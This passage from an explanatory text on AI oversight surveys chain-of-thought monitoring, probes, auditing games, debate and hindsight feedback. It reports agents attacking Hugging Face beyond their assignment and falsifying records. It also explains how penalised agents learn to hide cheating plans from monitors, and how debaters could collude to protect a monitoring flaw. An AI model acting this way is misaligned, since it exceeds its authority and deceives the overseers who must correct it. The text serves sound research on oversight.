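Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she lets it go ahead. The robot can ask her for a review, which carries a penalty of 100. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate is still +49 and she approves. She would stop the robot only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. The robot expects her to approve anyway, so it doesn't ask, even when it knows the stack will fall.

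If both of them understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, so she stops it. The table shows the value of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Bracket sound (70%) | Bracket hazardous (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | +430 | −840 | +49 |
| Robot always asks, operator approves | +330 | −940 | −51 |
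| Robot asks only about hazards, operator approves | +430 | −940 | +19 |
| Robot asks only about hazards, operator stops it | +430 | −100 | +271 |

The robot may not know what this operator wants. In Tong's example, it assigns a 50% chance to her wanting the retrieval to go ahead despite a hazard, in which case asking wastes 100. Asking about hazards is still worth 96 more on average than never asking. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would stop the robot is above 100/840, or about 12%.

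That threshold does not depend on how common hazards are. If only one bracket in a hundred were faulty, an operator who ignored requests would have even more reason to approve, but one who trusted them would still stop the robot every time it asked. A robot that asked about every retrieval would give her no information, and she would be back at +49 before any loss from asking. If the robot asks about every hazard and less than about 84% of the sound brackets, she should still stop it at each request, although each false alarm then loses a good retrieval.

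An operator who ignores requests at first can learn over repeated rounds. She might learn from seeing a stack topple, but only after the damage is done. The robot might also ask even when it expects her to approve, so that she takes the next request seriously. Tong shows that asking in every hazardous round can be worth more than never asking, but he does not work out the best way to combine requests with learning from accidents. His results are mathematical, and he reports no trials with real operators.

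The robot and the operator share the same reward in this game, so the robot gains nothing by misleading her. If the robot were instead trained on her approval, and she scored each proposal by her own estimate before seeing the result, the robot would get +49 for staying silent and nothing for giving a credible warning. Training would then teach it not to warn her.

A developer could instead reward accurate warnings separately, as OpenAI does with confessions. When the robot raises a warning, someone can inspect the bracket. But if the developer checks only the warnings, a robot that never raises one won't be penalized for failing to warn, so someone would also have to inspect a random sample of the shelves it did not warn about.

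## Reading the agent's reasoning and internal states

An overseer can also look for the agent's reasons without asking for them. Many current AI systems write a chain of thought, a text in which they plan and calculate before they act or answer. Unlike a confession, this text is part of the agent's work and is not addressed to the overseer, so it may contain things the agent would not have thought to report.

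In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated why. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including their full reasoning.

In their reasoning, many of the agents had already concluded that their exercise was impossible, and they hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR judged that this was probably their main motive. Their actions alone would also have fit a search for the answers to their exercises. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and joined because they thought it would help other agents. A developer who saw only the actions might have blamed unclear instructions and rewritten them,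 which would probably have done little good.

The agents' reasoning was available, but many records ran to millions of tokens and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They delegated most of the reading to a second group of agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose work they could not fully check either. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one summary, they failed to say clearly that an agent had behaved maliciously. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators.

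METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although the cases it found were small and obvious tests. People outside OpenAI have much less evidence. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version and had METR paraphrase others.

### How much the reasoning helps

An investigation like this can't show how often reading an agent's reasoning would reveal a problem that nobody suspected. To measure that, researchers need runs in which they already know what the agent did.

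METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tests how well AI monitors detect an agent's side task with and without access to its reasoning. METR gave the agent a main task, such as identifying a molecule from a description of laboratory measurements, and a side task, such as copying a line of text into a file. The monitor knew only about the main task and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that each monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average if they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% of the time if they could.

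Access to reasoning made less difference with another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out useful evidence, but monitors also caught this agent very often without the summaries. The figures are rough because there were only six main tasks and nine side tasks.

Suppose an agent does something forbidden in one run out of every 1,000, and the monitors perform as they did in METR's test. In 100,000 runs, a monitor that can read the agent's reasoning would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones, compared with 52 for a monitor that can't. But it would also flag about 5,000 runs with no violation, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that such a monitor can still be useful when the agent can easily try again. It would be much less useful if a person had to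 investigate every alarm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader set of tests that OpenAI researchers built in 2025. In some, the researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In the rest, the monitor predicts a property of the output that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests. Only this last group directly tests whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour.

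OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases passed).

One measure multiplies the share of cases a monitor should flag and does by the share it should leave alone and does, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. By this measure, METR's monitors would score 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.49 without GPT-5's reasoning and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 with it. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

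When an agent causes obvious harm, such as deleting a customer database, overseers can object without reading its reasoning. But a poor test score could mean that the agent lacks the ability or that it is deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI notes that actions alone may not show which.

Tests with hints are harder to score than they look, because nobody knows which answers the hint caused. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly in 40% of runs without a hint and 60% with one. The hint must account for at least a third of the correct answers in the second group:

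R = (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.33.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by taking the share of these correct answers that it attributes to the hint, dividing that share by R, and capping the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 30% of them to the hint scores 0.9. But it could get that score by flagging only answers that the agent would have got right without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this objection to a related measure, and warns that a higher score does not necessarily mean monitors have become better at detecting the answers an intervention caused.

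The benefit of reading the reasoning may also depend on who reads it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures this benefit by comparing the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning with the best possible one that sees only the prompt. Extra text can't hurt an ideal monitor, just as extra information can't hurt Holmström's principal. Real monitors are less reliable, and *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports cases in which a monitor spotted a violation from the answer alone but missed it after reading the reasoning.

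### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates this from legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the text. Suppose the agent advising on the supplier takes its conclusion from the consultant's memo, then writes three reasons for it based on late invoices. The manager could follow every line and still not learn that the conclusion came from the memo.

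The omission may not matter much if she can check the invoices, since three good reasons remain good whatever prompted the agent to look for them. But if she can't, she is relying on the agent's judgement, and it matters a great deal that a rival's consultant influenced that judgement. The agent may also have left out invoices that pointed the other way.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If an agent gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half probably did not determine it. The results depend on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model, so a model that passes on arithmetic might fail on contract advice.

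Another method is to give the model a misleading hint and check whether its reasoning or final answer acknowledges the hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this with open-weight reasoning models. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, it would have missed more than 90%. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so reading the reasoning would not have helped.

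Korbak and colleagues accept that written reasoning is incomplete, citing earlier studies that include work at Anthropic in 2025, but argue that it can still be useful for two reasons. The first is that models sometimes have to write down intermediate steps. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token they produce, so a longer calculation has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Because these models learn from human writing, people can usually read what they write.

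Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they do not need to. This reasoning has revealed much misbehaviour, but nothing guarantees that models will keep writing it out. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the harmless part of its plan. Some harmful actions need hardly any planning, especially once people have given an agent the authority to carry them out.

### What training does to the reasoning

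An agent's reasoning may be candid because developers often reward reasoning models only for their results. The reasoning may therefore contain plans that the models would lose reward for stating in an answer. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, even when they wanted to alter the record of their actions. METR suspects that this is partly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning.

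Penalising an agent for plans to cheat that appear in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. Suppose cheating on a task earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever a monitor reads a plan to cheat. An agent that writes down its plan and cheats now gets 0, but one that cheats without writing down its plan still gets 1. Training would favour the second agent, and the overseer would lose her evidence without any reduction in cheating.

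The penalty works if the agent can't cheat without writing out a plan, because honest work then earns the most reward. But the developer would have to know whether the agent can cheat without a written plan, and that could change as the agent becomes more capable.

Reasoning can also change when nobody scores it directly. According to Korbak and colleagues, rewarding polished answers may affect the reasoning because the same network produces both. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their ratings. Developers who show it to the public may face pressure to make it look safe. The earlier precaution of rewarding only results and keeping the record for audits applies here too. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend this in every case, because rewarding sound reasoning might improve an agent's behaviour enough to justify losing some evidence.

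OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors could learn less from Astra's reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less of it, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

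OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If so, avoiding such pressure isn't enough to keep reasoning informative. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that models must write down their plans for difficult tasks, though the argument may still hold for the hardest tasks.

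OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, as other tests of its actions also suggest. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model has become harder to monitor.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the agent's writing leaves something out, the overseer could look for it in the network that produced the writing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is what a model internally represents about a situation but does not report.

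In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that the owner can see only through a camera. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the owner chooses the sequence with the best-looking video. Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond, so the owner approves. But to predict the video correctly, the model may have had to represent the theft and the photograph, so it could contain the information she needs.

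The owner could train a second model, a reporter, to read the first model's internal activity and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" She would train it on cases where she is sure of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. One translates the first model's information about the diamond, so it would report the theft. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it would say that the diamond is safe. They disagree only when the video would fool the owner, and she can't label those cases.

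More labels of the same kind would not help. Let t(s) be the true answer in situation s, and h(s) the answer that the owner would believe. Her labels are always h(s). If she labels 10,000 situations and the video fools her in 100 of them, then

the reporter that gives t(s) matches 9,900 labels, and the reporter that gives h(s) matches all 10,000.

Training would therefore favor the reporter that repeats her mistakes. If she removes every doubtful case, both reporters match the same number of labels, and the result depends on which one is easier for training to find.

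There is some reason to hope that the reporter would be truthful. The predictor may use the diamond's location constantly, in which case the reporter would only have to read it off, while modelling a person's beliefs would take extra work. But the predictor may not represent the world in terms of diamonds and vaults. Translating its knowledge into those terms could then be more complicated than predicting what a person would say, particularly if the predictor already models people. ARC considered several ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and found conceivable cases in which each would fail.

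The owner could get better labels by sending investigators into the vault. This would rule out a reporter that gives the beliefs of someone watching the video, but not one that gives the beliefs of the investigators, who may also miss a good replica. Each improvement in the investigation reduces the number of cases in which the wrong reporter would do harm, and that may be enough for many uses. But ARC wanted a method that would work even when the predictor had information no investigator could discover. Christiano's earlier definition of an adequate overseer also requires this.

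### Probes and tampered measurements

The simplest kind of reporter is a probe, a small model trained to read one fact from another model's internal activity. Suppose that activity includes two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 if the model represents the diamond as present and −1 if it represents it as gone. The second, x₂, is +3 if the model expects the camera to show a diamond and −3 if it does not. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

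z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

It then gives the probability that the diamond is present as σ(z), where σ is the same function as in the model of a rater's choices.

In ordinary training examples, the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one. Weights of 2 and 0 would give z = 2 whenever the diamond is present, or 88% confidence. So would weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Developers often train probes to keep their weights small, which favours the second pair. When a thief leaves a photograph, x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +3, so this probe calculates

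z = 0.2 × (−1) + 0.6 × 3 = 1.6,

and reports an 83% chance that the diamond is present. The model knew about the theft, but the probe mostly read its expectation about the camera.

The developer can correct this by staging some thefts with photographs and labelling them as thefts. Weights of 0.2 and 0.6 now give the wrong answer on those examples, and only weights of 2 and 0 give z = 2 when the diamond is present and z = −2 when it is gone. But one of the network's many other numbers might represent whether the developer's staff would discover the theft, which is true of every theft they staged. A probe that relied on that number would pass the test and fail on a theft that nobody staged.

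The photograph is an example of measurement tampering, in which an agent makes a measurement look good without producing the result it is supposed to show. The falsified entries in the Hugging Face records are a real example. Adding more sensors makes tampering harder but doesn't solve the problem if the agent can affect all of them. A probe might help because it reads the agent's representation of what happened, which may differ from what the sensors show.

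Probes could also help when the written reasoning doesn't mention what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests monitoring a model's internal activity for the 11.8% of cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. OpenAI says activity monitoring is one of the alternatives it is investigating after the decline in Astra's monitorability.

However, the information may be present without having influenced the answer. A model could represent that a memo came from a rival's consultant without using that fact in its advice. To find out whether the information mattered, researchers would have to change it inside the network and see whether the advice changed. A probe can also miss information the model has, because, as Mahran points out, it can't distinguish internal states that give it the same reading. If developers penalise an agent whenever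 a probe detects cheating, they may teach it to represent cheating in a way the probe misses, just as they might with written reasoning.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test these methods in an auditing game, where one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to discover it. The fault is a hidden objective in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) and deliberate underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

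The main advantage is that the organisers know the right answer. They can also give the auditors different kinds of access and compare the results. For instance, one team might only chat with the model, while another could inspect its internal activity and a third could search its training data. If the first team failed and the third succeeded, that would suggest the training data contained something the auditors needed, though a single game could not rule out that the third team was more skilled.

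Success at finding a planted fault doesn't show how well the same auditors would do with a natural one. A team in a game usually has good reason to think there is something to find. Suppose it identifies 75% of planted objectives but also reports an objective in 10% of normal models. If one ordinary model in 100 has a hidden objective, the chance that a report is correct is

(0.01 × 0.75) / (0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.07.

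Most of its reports would then be false, even though the team had done well in the game.

Planted faults may also leave clearer traces. If the organisers created an objective by training the model on documents about it, auditors with the training data could search for those documents. A fault that arose from thousands of slightly mistaken ratings would leave no such documents to find, and it might not be an objective that anyone could state in a sentence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced impossible exercises, held mistaken beliefs about the scorer and were ready to help other agents. METR also had the advantage of knowing that an attack had taken place.

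Developers also fix the faults they find, which leaves auditors with the faults that the developers' methods missed. Suppose a model begins with 100 faults and the developer's methods detect 80. Once the developer has fixed those, an auditor using the same methods will find none of the remaining 20. Yet in an auditing game, the same methods might still detect 80% of newly planted faults.

In other respects, a planted fault could be harder to find than a natural one, because organisers can train a model specifically to conceal its objective, while a model with a natural fault may have no tendency to hide it. By contrast, the agents in METR's monitoring test had instructions to be discreet about their side tasks but no special training in concealment, and they often acted suspiciously. Monitors that caught 80% of those runs might catch fewer by an agent with more practice, or more by one that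 had no reason to conceal what it was doing.

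## Giving the judge help through debate, comparison and hindsight

An overseer who can't read an agent's records or internal activity could hear from a second agent that has seen the same material. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge may learn things neither would have volunteered.

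### A question about a story the judge has not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea in an experiment where the judge's main disadvantage was a lack of context. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so the judges were about as able as the debaters, but only the debaters could read the science fiction story that each question was about. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Because the stories were fictional, outside knowledge helped little.

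Suppose the question is whether a pilot landed on a moon to rescue his brother or to steal fuel. The judge first records how likely she thinks each answer is, usually about 50%. One debater must argue for the rescue and the other for the theft. Each writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. The judge receives both statements together so that she can't guess who is lying from who takes longer. She then writes questions or comments, updates her probabilities, and either ends the debate or asks for another round, in which the debaters can answer each other.

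Each statement can include up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which the judge sees highlighted in yellow. Certification confirms that the words appear in the story, but not that they are true. The debater defending the rescue might quote the pilot saying, "I came for my brother," when a later scene reveals that he has no brother. The opposing debater can quote that later scene, which a single expert advising the judge could leave out.

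At the end, the judge's score is

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked to continue. The formula rewards her for reporting her real confidence. If she is 80% sure but reports 95%, her average score falls by about 0.2. It also gives her a reason not to prolong the debate until the experts have revealed most of the story.

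The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

### How accurate the judges were

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as the experts. Their software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in each study.

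| Judges and experts | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

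Some of these figures are approximate. The 50% reflects the judges' starting probabilities, the 92.5% in the first two rows is an estimate, and the 89% comes from other people who had read the stories.

Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, so debate's advantage did not come from showing judges more of the text. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had a strong reason to quote.

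Debate made no significant difference with GPT-4, partly because the model argued badly. It repeated quotations the judge had already seen, and as a consultant it lied so clumsily that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues improved their debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

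In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with language models in every role. When the judge could not read the source article, debate beat consultancy, and it also beat the judge working alone unless the judge was the weakest model. But every judge did best when it could read the article, so a developer who can show the judge the source should do that first. Debate is more useful when the source is too long for the judge to read, although articles of this length are only a modest test of that.

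### Accuracy and reward can come apart

Debate easily outperforms a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that deciding whether to accept one model's answer is a kind of consultancy, but real models choose their own answers and are often right.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined cases where the model argued for the answer it preferred. On the tasks with a hidden article, it preferred the right answer 88% of the time. Judges in consultancy found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy on these tasks was lower than in consultancy.

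A less accurate judge can be better for training. Suppose 88% of a model's answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is right 88% of the time, but the model gets the same reward for right and wrong answers and learns nothing. If, after a debate, she instead accepts 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, she is right only 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 81% of the time, but the model now gets more reward on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

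### When nobody has a hidden text

Debate's advantage over judging alone mostly disappeared when Kenton and colleagues gave the judge and debaters the same information. On questions about subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 as a judge and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It made both the weakest and the strongest judges worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters.

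These judge models are now old, but newer models give mixed results too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and gave nobody a source text. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed.

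People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because the two groups started at different levels, debate looks better if you compare the changes than if you compare the final scores, which differ by about nine points. Even after debate, people did not do much better than guessing between two answers. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting gave 65.3% accuracy. The researchers also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

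AI judges had less room to improve. Without an induced false belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of identical judges, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

The difference between human and AI judges may have to do with hidden context. Claude Opus 4.5 had no document to read from, but it had learned facts about these subjects that the human judges lacked, whereas the AI judges already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

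Other recent experiments also give no simple ranking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy with both human and AI judges. But in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative procedure for resolving disagreements between two models beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with weak AI judges, so competition may not be the best way to use a second expert.

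None of these experiments trained the debaters to win. Such training could make them more informative or better at fooling the judge, and there is early evidence of both. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training through debate improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Another found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

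### Why a debate can fail

In these experiments, one of the two answers was always right and one debater always had to defend it. In practice, both debaters may be wrong. Suppose two copies of a model read the supplier's records and both misread clause 14. They may argue over late deliveries without either telling the manager that the company can leave the contract today. If she used two different models, they would be less likely to share the mistake, but models trained on similar data may still misread the same clause.

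Debaters could also share an interest in hiding something from the judge. Normally, one debater gains whenever the other loses, but if both want to preserve a security flaw that lets AI systems avoid monitoring, the debater who should expose it may prefer to lose. The judge would see an ordinary debate with a weak argument on one side.

Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which his answer is correct. But a short quotation can't support every true claim. For example, no single record shows that the supplier is usually late. One debater can quote genuine records of ten late deliveries, and the other can quote genuine records of ten punctual ones. The manager would need a program to count all the deliveries.

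Knowledge that a model absorbed in training is harder to verify, because no quotation tool can check it. After reading thousands of contracts, a model might recognise that a penalty is unusually harsh without being able to say which contracts taught it that. Khan and colleagues expect stronger models to have more of this knowledge.

Claims that something is absent can be easier to judge. If one debater says that the records contain no penalty for leaving, the other can refute the claim with a single quotation. If the second debater doesn't produce one, that is evidence for the claim, provided that he has searched competently and wants to win.

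Judges can decide wrongly even when they have good evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates human judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other. Requiring a second round would prevent the last error.

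### Comparing answers instead of judging them

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask the overseer an easier question than which answer is better. Several agents separately report on the same source. An AI critic sees two reports at a time and decides whether they come from the same source, without needing to see the source itself.

Suppose two agents each summarise the records of 50 suppliers. The critic sometimes receives two summaries of the same supplier's records and sometimes summaries of different suppliers'. The agents' score is

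(share of matching pairs recognised) + (share of mismatched pairs rejected) − 1.

If the critic recognises 90% of the matching pairs and rejects 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. An agent that writes "renewal carries some risks" about every supplier scores about 0, because the critic has nothing to match.

This score estimates a form of mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the first agent reports x and the second reports y about the same source. If the reports were unrelated, this would equal P(x)P(y), so the measure adds up the differences:

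I = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

Apart from sampling error, the critic's score cannot exceed I, and it equals I when the critic separates matching from mismatched pairs as well as possible.

An agent should do well by reporting truthfully because of a result called the data-processing inequality. If Y₁ and Y₂ are what the two agents learned from the source, and the first agent changes its report to θ(Y₁), then

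I(θ(Y₁); Y₂) ≤ I(Y₁; Y₂).

The first agent can lose information by altering its report, but it can't add information about what the second agent saw. For example, suppose half of the contracts let the company leave, and each agent says whether a contract does and reads 90% of them correctly.

| How the agents report | First agent's accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly, with unrelated errors | 90% | 0.32 |
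| The first replaces one answer in five with a coin toss | 82% | 0.26 |
| The first always says the opposite of what it found | 10% | 0.32 |
| Both report honestly and make the same errors | 90% | 0.50 |

Honest answers score higher than random ones, but an agent that reverses every answer scores as well as an honest one because its reports carry the same information. The guarantee is therefore only that no such manipulation scores higher than honesty, not that the top-scoring report is true.

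Shared errors are worse, since they raise the score from 0.32 to 0.50 without making either agent more accurate. The agents' agreement is then weak evidence, as it was for the two dentists with the same bad habit. Robertson and Koyejo assume in their proof that each agent changes only its own report and that the agents share no source of randomness. They acknowledge that agents could also raise their scores by adding overlapping but useless detail. If both agents began each summary with the supplier's registration number, the critic could match every pair and the manager would learn nothing about the contract.

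The researchers tested the method on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, using about 30 kinds of agent for each task. Some agents were faithful, while others distorted the source or made little effort. The researchers checked whether the method gave higher scores to pairs of faithful reports than to pairs with one bad report. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method achieved 0.70 to 0.77 on translations and summaries but only 0.54 on reviews. It did better than an AI judge of quality on nine of the ten datasets, even though that judge could consult a reference.

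On one summarisation dataset, the method stayed above 0.70 when the researchers changed the reports' capitalisation or inserted repeated patterns. But they did not test agents that tried to increase their overlap, the manipulation that training on this score would be most likely to encourage.

### Waiting for the result

An overseer may find out what the agent knew when she sees the consequences of its advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* to train shopping assistants. In their main task, a chatbot sees the prices and eight features of three products, and the customer must ask about whatever she cannot see. In ordinary RLHF, the chatbot's reward depends on a rating given as soon as the conversation ends. A customer who wants 8K resolution may give a high rating to a chatbot that falsely says a cheap television has it.

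The alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until after the purchase. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator then chooses between two conversations. The outcome depends on the television, not on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the customer's expectations. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's words cannot influence it.

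The researchers trained small Llama models with 10,000 simulated comparisons per task and then tested them with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The table also shows a measure of how good each decision was, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

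| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On average, customers of the RLHF chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, yet their first ratings were about as high as the other group's.

The task suited hindsight unusually well, because the product table settled whether a television had 8K resolution. For the supplier contract, a simulation would need to predict next year's deliveries and prices, and if it relied on the same misread date as the agent, it would make the same bad advice look right. People who bought nothing also received no new information before their second rating, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. Similarly, if the manager follows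 the advice not to renew, she will never see how renewing would have turned out.

Waiting for the real outcome doesn't help if it comes too late (as with the bison diet), stays hidden (as with the network attack) or does too much harm (as with the warehouse stack). In those cases, the overseer needs someone who can judge the work beforehand.

### Judges who have already worked on the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses researchers with unpublished papers as such judges. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a paper it cannot find online, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. They already know which approaches they tried and what evidence they needed, while an ordinary reviewer would have to work this out in a few hours.

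The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model differs from what the model was built for. For each, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for running experiments. The agents completed the engineering almost without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts.

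One author, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside a model would work after it had tried a few without success. The team behind the other paper found the agent's choice of personality traits arbitrary. They also saw some merit in the work, since the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. But these reviewers listed the most serious objections alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never did, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

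The same problem limits what we can learn from the study about the authors as judges. They never graded a good AI paper, so we don't know whether they would have recognised one, especially if it took a different approach from theirs. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, which suggests that the poor results were not specific to one model or its software. But two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

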